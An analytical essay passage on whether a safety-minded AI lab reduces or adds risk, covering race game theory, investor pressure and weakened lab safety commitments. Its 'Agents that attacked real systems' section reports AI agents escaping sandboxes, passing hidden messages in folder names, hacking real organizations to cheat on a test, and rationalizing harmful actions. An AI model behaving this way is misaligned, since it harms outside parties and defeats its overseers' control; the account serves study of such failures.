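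Amodei's public remarks were more flexible. In a 2023 interview he said that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" of late 2022, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. He may not have known about the rumor at OpenAI. He thought Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, but should build models reasonably close to the best so that it could do its safety work.

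Anthropic gave investors a different impression. In a pitch that leaked in April 2023, it said it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This could be consistent with what Gwern understood, since a company could build the strongest model and release a weaker one, but it is an odd thing to tell investors if the plan is to avoid getting ahead.

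When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised the model as better than its competitors' models. Critics replied that either the advertising was misleading or Anthropic was now advancing the frontier. Defenders pointed out that, except on one test of difficult science questions, Claude 3 was barely better than GPT-4, which was then a year old. One person who had since joined Anthropic wrote that its strategy had been to think carefully about each release and had never ruled out advancing the state of the art.

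Claude 3 probably did little to speed up the race, because OpenAI and Google were already racing by then. There is stronger evidence from late 2025 that Anthropic speeds up its rivals. Reuters reports that OpenAI moved more resources into its coding tool after Anthropic released a powerful update to its own. OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

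In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak complains that the statement does not discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, or the strong incentives its founders, funders and staff would have to accelerate. The statement treated any acceleration mainly as something Anthropic could manage through its own choices about research and releases, but rivals can react even to an unreleased product.

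### Founders who left to do it better

Musk helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Google, and founded xAI in 2023 because he distrusted OpenAI. He argued that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of it. That March, he had also signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing hard by the time xAI had a product, so xAI probably had little effect on when they released theirs. It added more to the race through new money and a huge data center in Memphis.

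Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Without products, the company doesn't force rivals to release chatbots early, but it does compete with them for researchers and chips, and it raised $1 billion within months. Its rivals would almost certainly have continued at much the same pace without it.

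Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all have founders who helped build OpenAI. The risk a lab adds therefore includes some of the risk its former staff go on to create. Altman and Musk could hardly have predicted in 2015 that OpenAI's staff would go on to found three competitors, but anyone founding a careful lab today should expect some of its best people to eventually leave because they think they could be more careful on their own.

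### Whether the race was already on

Much of the case against entry depends on whether rivals are racing. Grace illustrates this with simple games in which two players each have ten units of wealth. In an arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, so both should build. In a game where building always destroys everything, neither player should build.

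She then combines the two, so that building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. A player who builds alone loses 1 unit on average, and the one who holds back loses 10. If both build, each loses 6. Each player's best choice is now to copy the other, building if the other builds and holding back otherwise.

Under these payoffs, copying is best when the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. That range is well above the 5–10% chance of human extinction that the median researcher gave in a survey Grace cites. But extinction is much worse than losing a race, and if destruction means losing 100 units instead of 10, copying is best from about 8% upward. Below that, each player should build regardless of what the other does.

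If the labs are in a situation like this, a careful lab that wrongly believes its rivals are racing can start the race it fears. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a more recent essay by a philosophy teacher, also rejects the usual view that racing is a lab's best choice whatever its rivals do.

Grace also describes a case in which a lab should stay out of a race that has already started. A rival puts all its effort into capabilities. The careful lab has an even chance of winning if it does the same and no chance if it works only on safety, but the rival gets half the value of its safety work. Even if the rival is somewhat more likely to use AGI badly, the careful lab does best by working only on safety, because it is better for a rival that is halfway to being safe to win than for the careful lab to win without any safety. This result depends heavily on how much of the safety work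 the rival would use.

Those who favor entry reply that appeals for restraint work best on people who already care about safety, so the careful slow down and the reckless reach transformative AI first. Grace attributes this argument to the blogger Scott Alexander. It is a serious one, and it has grown stronger with each new competitor since 2015, when few companies were trying to build AGI. One more lab in 2026 would change the pace much less than OpenAI did, though it would also have a smaller chance of winning.

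### The overhang argument

Some people at OpenAI went further and argued that early speed is good for safety. Computing power gets cheaper every year whether or not anyone uses it for AI. If developers wait, an overhang builds up, meaning that far more computing power is available than their models use. Whoever resumes development can then make a sudden leap, which leaves society little time to adapt. Developers who start early use up the overhang gradually.

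Altman wrote in 2023 that AI might be safest if it arrived soon but developed gradually, partly because this would reduce the overhang. Christiano judged in hindsight that this effect had been real, and guessed that it outweighed all the extra direct work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower five years earlier.

One can check part of this with Anthropic's figures. In the mid-2010s, the computing power used for the largest models grew tenfold each year. Under Moore's law, chips double in power about every two years, so better chips explain a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and the remaining factor of about seven came from spending more. A two-year delay would have made chips twice as good, which equals less than four months of growth at the tenfold annual pace. Even if developers had made up those months as soon as the delay ended, they would still have been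 behind by most of the two years.

The larger overhang was money that nobody had yet decided to spend. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending had a lot of room to grow. In principle, a late starter could have gone from a small model to a billion-dollar one in a single step. But investors paid for large models because slightly smaller ones had worked, and a late starter would have needed to convince them the same way.

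Early speed also encourages companies to make more chips. The success of ChatGPT led to an enormous expansion of data centers. Progress has since sped up, at least at Anthropic, whereas it should have slowed if the early start had only used up a fixed supply of chips. This doesn't refute the argument, because progress might have been even more abrupt after a later start, but there is little sign so far that early speed is leading to slower progress later.

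The overhang argument is more convincing against a short pause in training. If every lab had to stop large training runs for six months, they would probably keep buying chips and testing ideas on small models, then start enormous runs as soon as the pause ended. A lab that never enters the race has the opposite effect, because it buys no chips and so gives chipmakers less reason to expand. The overhang is therefore a reason to design a pause carefully, for instance by limiting chips as well as training, but a poor reason to found another lab.

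### An entrant that slows the others down

A new competitor could in theory make A negative. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes this entrant as a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. Switzerland is pursuing a similar model.

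A more careful competitor could weaken a firm's reason to race, as the invented numbers from the earlier five-firm race illustrate. A catastrophe was worth −1,000 to every firm. Winning was worth −120 to a firm and losing to an equally dangerous rival −200, so every firm wanted to win. Now suppose a firm's main competitor is a public project with only a 5% chance of catastrophe. Losing to it is worth −50, so the firm should prefer losing to winning unless it can cut its own risk below about 14%.

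The project has this effect only if it has a real chance of finishing first. Otherwise the firms still expect to lose to one another, and they race as before. The danger must also be large compared with the prize. If safe AGI were worth 1,000 to the winner instead of 100, winning with a 20% risk would be worth 600, and a firm would race even against a perfectly safe project. A government might also abandon its caution if it feared a foreign competitor.

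Polborn's earlier model makes other assumptions and gives a less encouraging result. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of dangerous activity can last, so a newcomer's carefulness makes no difference.

A private lab that needs revenue is a poor substitute for the public project. Taxpayers can fund a slow project for years, while a company has to sell models to customers who compare them with its rivals' latest releases. It must stay near the frontier to have a realistic chance of winning, and the products that keep it there pressure other labs to speed up.

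The idea also applies to companies. UChicago Harris reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. Anthropic came closest in 2022, when it kept a strong chatbot off the market, but its competitors had no commitment to rely on. To have the effect of a cautious public entrant, a private lab would need to make a promise that rivals could check and that it could not easily abandon when money ran short.

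## Whether a careful lab keeps its commitments under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made public promises about what they would do when caution put them at a competitive disadvantage, and both have since weakened some of those promises. If competition leads a careful lab to weaken its promises, that raises C, the chance of catastrophe if that lab builds transformative AI first.

### How a mission wears down

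Frontier labs repeatedly need new money, and investors set terms for providing it. In December 2024, OpenAI said that investors putting in such large sums "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, it kept the right to halve the total if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

Suppliers also expect payment whether or not a model is safe enough to sell. If a lab owed a hypothetical $100 billion a year for computing power, each week of delay would cost it almost $2 billion in computing bills alone. A supplier may be an investor too. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November.

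Employees who own shares have a personal stake in growth. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to remove him, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The dismissal had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. It is unclear how much the money mattered, because many of the staff were also loyal to Altman and the board gave little explanation for its decision.

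Customers add to the pressure, because a business that has built its products on one lab's model can switch if a rival releases its next version first.

The most dangerous pressure may come from the lab's mission, through the argument that a lab which falls behind can't help anyone. The lab in the earlier examples has a one-in-three chance of winning and a 15% risk of catastrophe against its rivals' 20%, so it lowers the total risk by 1.67 percentage points. Dropping a slow test would raise its own risk to 16% but improve its chance of winning to one in two. That would increase the benefit to 2 points, so even a sincere safety team might agree to it. Then the rivals speed up too, the lab's chance falls back to one in three, and the benefit drops to 1.33 points. Dropping a second test now looks worthwhile for the same reason. After the rivals respond again, the benefit is 1 point, 40% less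 than at the start, although each decision looked right when the lab made it.

### OpenAI's structure and its promises

When OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned anything above that to the nonprofit. The for-profit's operating agreement put the mission and the charter's principles ahead of profit. In May 2025 Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when there might be one dominant AGI project, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured that October. The nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft about 27%.

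OpenAI had wanted to go further and end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it gave up that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware also obtained a condition that the company's directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. On paper, this is a stricter duty than that of Anthropic's directors, who must balance the mission against those interests. A committee of the foundation can also block a model's release. Because state officials deserve much of the credit for these protections, the protections are weak evidence that a lab's own good intentions survive competition.

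OpenAI's charter promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But it left OpenAI to judge the other project's chances, its values and whether it was ahead.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise and is not behaving as if it applies, whatever the promise's formal status. It could reasonably answer that no rival is clearly ahead of it. But a close race has no clear leader, so the promise has no effect in the situation where it would be most useful.

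OpenAI's pledge of computing power was easier to check. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

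Altman restated the pledge that summer as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. This could be a bigger commitment than the original, since OpenAI's total compute was growing fast. But it is much harder to verify, because a company can count profitable safety work, such as teaching a chatbot to follow instructions, toward the total.

In May 2026 a jury found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, so his lawsuit did not settle whether a court would hold OpenAI to its founding aims. Such cases are hard to bring when a lab changes gradually, because the first small steps give little ground for complaint and the deadline to sue may pass before the overall direction is obvious.

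### Anthropic's trust and its shareholders

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of the directors, to resist this kind of drift. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the general vote. Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

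The November listing therefore did not give outside shareholders the votes to make Anthropic hurry, but it did give everyone at the company a share price to watch. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. An employee with $10 million of stock who sold that 10% would still hold $9 million, and would lose $1.8 million if news of a pause cut the price by 20%. Many people would accept that loss to prevent a disaster, but it is harder to stay objective about an ambiguous test result when one reading of it would cost them that much money.

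Zinner reports that the listing also brought Anthropic about $117 billion after costs, by the company's own estimate. A company with that much cash can withstand a delay more easily than one that soon has to impress investors, but the founders decide whether to use the money that way.

### Whether Anthropic would pause alone

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic wrote, as quoted in PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

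The commitment was never quite absolute. The 2023 version made an exception for an emergency in which a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote added in October 2024 went further, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic promised to admit how high the overall risk was and to press the US government to regulate.

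Version 3.0, released in February 2026, made this exception the general rule. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update the policy has had. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor quotes one executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

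Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It retains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay for as long as that takes. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt as cheaply, though not necessarily to delay until it has done so.

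Neither promise to delay covers a close race against at least one careless competitor. Anthropic's promise applies when it is well ahead, and OpenAI's old promise to stop competing and assist a rival applies when OpenAI is behind.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its promises don't cover. But any company is free to pause, and a commitment is useful because it lets outsiders know what the company will do even when it would rather not do it.

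The change first mattered in November, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-driven progress. Under the 2025 policy, meeting a broadly similar threshold required security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing the model's files. Few people think any AI company has security that strong. Anthropic would have had to achieve it, find a temporary measure that worked as well, or stop training stronger models. Under the new rules, it has to carry out ambitious security research, log and monitor all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically, and report on its progress. Comparable security is now a recommendation for the industry.

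Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said in the share filing that disclosed the decision that it was still evaluating the implications. The policy lets Anthropic act on progress it expects as well as progress it has observed. This part of the policy is stricter than it might have been, because waiting for test scores to confirm an acceleration would mean acting after the research behind it was finished.

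### METR and the August risk report

The new policy relies heavily on risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. If the company no longer promises to stop at a fixed threshold, outsiders need an accurate account of the current risks. METR's criticism of the August 2026 report is therefore more serious than it appears from the small numbers involved.

METR thought that the public description of the speedup as less than a factor of 2 understated the 1.97 it had calculated from the private version. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. "Less than 2" was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but it would also have been true of 1.2, so readers could not tell how close to 2 the estimate was.

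Some of the details favor Anthropic. In its private report, the company judged the central estimate more likely to be too high than too low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Nobody has shown that anyone meant to mislead. But a threshold of exactly 2 gives a company a reason to describe 1.97 as below the threshold rather than at it.

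METR had earlier found inadequate support for the February report's conclusion about automated research. It pointed out that staff surveys are hard to calibrate, and that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. In August, Anthropic estimated this partial acceleration, so the criticism may have had some effect.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Both are co-founders, so they have a great deal of their own wealth in the company. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust can also ask for an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August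 report. His opinion of the company still improved moderately, because it had disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet.

### If rivals do not match the safeguards

All three of the leading American labs have written their competitors into their safety policies.

| Developer | Policy and date | How rivals' behavior matters | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
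| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0, February 2025 | Following the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | None attached to the clause |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Does not promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone | Must delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

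OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default and can loosen them only after a specific event. Of the three clauses, OpenAI's gives outsiders the most to check, because the company has promised to say publicly when it uses the clause. The *Preparedness Framework* leaves the decision to the company's leadership, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI said in 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Max Tegmark, who runs a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, criticized the clause when it first appeared (Fortune, 2025).

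Google has revised its framework twice since the version in the table, most recently on April 17, 2026, so the quoted sentence reflects the company's thinking in 2025 and may not be its current rule. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges the latest version an improvement overall but says that its new governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

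The reasoning behind these clauses is better for some dangers than for others. If a rival's unguarded model will already help a terrorist make a weapon, a second unguarded model adds little danger, because the terrorist needs only one. But a second system that might escape its developer's control can add almost as much risk as the first. If each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second raises the total from 10% to 19%. A rival's carelessness is therefore a reasonable excuse for relaxing a filter on dangerous questions, but a poor one for relaxing the checks on whether a lab can control its own AI. None of the clauses in the table makes this distinction.

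A promise to stay "more protective" than the least careful competitor lets that competitor set the standard. A lab that used to test for ten weeks could cut its testing to three weeks and still keep this promise if a rival released a comparable model after only two weeks of testing.

### Less time for testing

The best-documented cases of shortened testing come from OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. According to the Journal, an analysis after the release found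 that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities turned up only two months into testing. Also in April 2025, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with limited access. Particle.news noted criticism of OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

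OpenAI says that automated tests have made safety testing more efficient, and they probably have, since a computer can put a million questions to a model overnight. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. The GPT-4 tester's account suggests that people sometimes need weeks with a model before they know what to look for.

These reports rely largely on anonymous employees, and no equally detailed account exists for Google or Anthropic. That may be because they test more patiently or because fewer of their staff have talked to journalists. The reports fit the theory that competition shortens testing, and for GPT-4o they name the competitor. But a lab might also rush because it has promised customers a release date.

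### Adaptation or erosion

Anthropic began its defense of its 2026 rewrite by arguing that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The entry condition supports part of this argument. In the running example, if a promise forced the lab out of the race, the whole benefit of its entry would be lost, unless the pause had gained enough time or influence to make up for it.

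A lab may also have good reasons to revise its policies, since rules based on its 2023 guesses about AI can stop making sense as it learns more. Anthropic first required a round of tests every three months and later changed this to every six, explaining that the shorter interval had made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. It had disclosed that it finished one round three days late.

The promise to pause is harder to defend in this way. Anthropic knew in 2023 that its competitors might not follow its example. When it dropped the promise, it also admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Staff had joined the company and officials had trusted it partly because of what it said it would do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think that Anthropic broke its commitments and that other labs' promises are now worth less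 too. If they are right, the rewrite reduced I, the lab's influence on its rivals, as well as raising C.

The timing of a change can help show whether a lab is adapting a commitment or eroding it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Its reasoning was plausible, since few employees could steal a model and the main worry was large numbers of users getting past the filters. But if a company only ever finds such reasons just before a rule takes effect, it is probably looking for ways to loosen the rule.

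Some of the changes have been real improvements. In 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and the company now has to disclose when it redacts a public risk report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished an automated system for finding holes in its biological-weapons filters almost three months early. None of these improvements required Anthropic to hold back a model while a competitor went ahead. A costly delay would be much stronger evidence that it keeps its commitments under competition, especially if it announced its reasons beforehand and kept to them after a rival had taken some of its customers.

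Figures on how a lab divides its compute between capabilities and safety would also help, if the lab published them every year, kept the definition fixed, and let an outsider check them. Such figures would have shown within months that OpenAI was not keeping its Superalignment pledge.

The clearest evidence may come if competition eases. Anthropic says it gave up its promise because rivals were racing and governments were not regulating them. That reason will disappear if Congress passes the kind of law Amodei has proposed or the other labs adopt strong safeguards. If Anthropic then made a commitment at least as strict as the one from 2023, that would suggest it had only adapted to its circumstances. Finding a new reason not to commit would suggest that its caution had eroded.

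## Whether a mission-driven lab does anything its rivals would not

According to the distinctiveness objection, a mission-driven lab will do little that its rivals would not have done without it, even if it keeps every promise it makes.

The leading labs hire from the same pool of researchers, who bring ideas with them when they change jobs. They train similar neural networks on similar chips, sell to the same businesses and face the same laws. A lab that spends far more on safety than its rivals has to recover the cost from customers who mostly can't see the difference, while one that spends far less risks lawsuits, embarrassing accidents and the loss of staff who care about safety. These pressures may push both toward the same level of caution, whatever their founders intended.

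This drift shrinks the gap between R and C in the entry condition, p(R − C) + (1 − p)I > A. The lab in the earlier examples could add up to 1.67 percentage points of risk without doing net harm. If its own risk drifts from 15% to 19%, against its rivals' 20%, that limit falls to 0.33 points. If each month of lost preparation adds 0.5 points of risk, the lab would do net harm by speeding up the field by three weeks.

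A small gap also limits how much good the lab can do by example. A rival that copied everything the lab does would be only as safe as the lab, so copying can't lower the rival's risk by more than R − C. If R − C is one point, winning and setting an example together can't be worth more than one point.

### Whether careful people should work there

People argue about this most when deciding whether to take a job at a frontier lab. Opponents of taking such jobs say that every lab's main output is research that makes AI more capable, whatever its stated mission. Some add that a good safety team makes a company look safer than it is, so the public and governments let it keep growing.

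Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude, published an account of his doubts about the move. He takes seriously the argument that frontier companies do more harm than good by default and that Anthropic is no exception. He replies that these companies are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, such as setting good standards for evaluating danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic than with it, though he says he is less sure than he would like to be.

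This is the impression of one person who was about to join Anthropic, though he is hardly promoting it. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks the company itself could cause that or play an important part in it.

Carlsmith also points out that a job can be worth doing at a company that shouldn't exist. A safety researcher might do a lot of good at a reckless lab by making it slightly less reckless. So the number of thoughtful people who choose to work at Anthropic is poor evidence that founding it was a good idea. He worries that the company already employs too much of the field's safety talent. If those researchers would have done similar work at a university, a nonprofit or a rival, Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for their work.

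The objection combines three claims that need separate evidence: that a mission-driven lab's products are not distinctive, that its safety work is not distinctive, and that it would behave like its rivals in a crisis.

### Similar products

The claim about products is mostly right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 within days of its release, and both companies sell chatbots, coding tools and agents to much the same customers. They have also moved into the same new markets. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

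Similar products can still differ in how dangerous they are. It matters more whether a careful lab's models behave better when something goes wrong, and events in the summer of 2026 provided some evidence about this.

### Agents that attacked real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it happened. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret answer called a flag. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or talk to agents working on other tasks.

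In May, agents in training had learned to leave one another notes in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then exploited the service to connect to the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a security incident in early July didn't know how much it mattered. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the notes, and testing resumed. By July 8, the agents had made a new message board by hiding messages in folder names.

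The agents then found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally exposed online, and used them with previously unknown security flaws to run their own commands on dozens of the company's servers. METR investigated and found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

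The agents were trying to cheat on a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the flag by cheating, but they had read online that the grader also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

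On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. This prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the tests.

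The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It recognized that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published booby-trapped software in a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had correctly reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
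- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

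Anthropic distinguished its incidents from OpenAI's by stressing that OpenAI's agents had used an unknown flaw to break out of isolation, while Claude had used access that was left open. It added that its newest model had stopped on realizing that the target was real. These differences are important, but Anthropic judged itself too generously when it said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledged two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both descriptions would fit OpenAI's agents, some of which noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized and then helped to do it.

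In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misunderstanding about access can't explain what happened. In Anthropic's July review, only 6 of 141,006 runs led to a break-in. The tests and models were different, but the contrast suggests that a very low rate across many runs offers little reassurance about a model with a hard task and open internet access.

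Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added some milder cases in October. For example, Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a digital key. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

Anthropic was also no quicker than OpenAI to notice. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents about ten days after it began, although it had missed warning signs since May. Anthropic took around three months to find its earliest April break-in and seven months to find the one from January. The two organizations it managed to contact in July hadn't noticed anything either.

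None of this shows that the labs' models are equally dangerous, because nobody put them through the same test. OpenAI's incident was clearly worse. But despite its extra attention to alignment, Anthropic had not produced models it could trust with a difficult hacking task and access to the live internet. Amodei drew a similar conclusion in September, writing that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

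The companies also responded in similar ways. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. Both published detailed accounts and asked METR for an independent review. This convergence is welcome, and some of it came from OpenAI's influence on Anthropic, which might not have found its own break-ins for months if OpenAI had kept quiet.

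### Safety research and outside ratings

Anthropic's safety research is easier to tell apart from its rivals'. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's models might autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible, and published METR's independent review alongside their findings. Anthropic has also published case studies of AI agents altering records or hiding changes to code, so that other developers can measure similar failures.

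The sabotage report was practice for the regular risk reports that Anthropic's own policy now requires. In early 2026 Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to go ahead with a model in such a structured way. But they noted that the contents looked broadly consistent with what California law and the European Union's code of practice expect companies to report. If so, Anthropic's rivals would have had to do much of this analysis anyway, though perhaps not in public.

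Other labs have their own strengths. A Future of Life Institute panel ranked Anthropic first in five of six areas, but put OpenAI first in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. The panel also praised Google DeepMind for its watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content.

The panel gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and it failed xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 (eWEEK, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026).

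A careful lab does much more good if it displaces a reckless one, so how much difference Anthropic makes depends on which company would have taken its place. Anthropic looks very careful compared with xAI. But OpenAI and Google would probably have picked up most of its customers and many of its researchers, and they are less than one grade behind it on safety.

The ratings have limits. The panel relied on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a lab can raise its grade by being more open without becoming any safer. The panel also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before anyone outside the labs knew about the summer's incidents.

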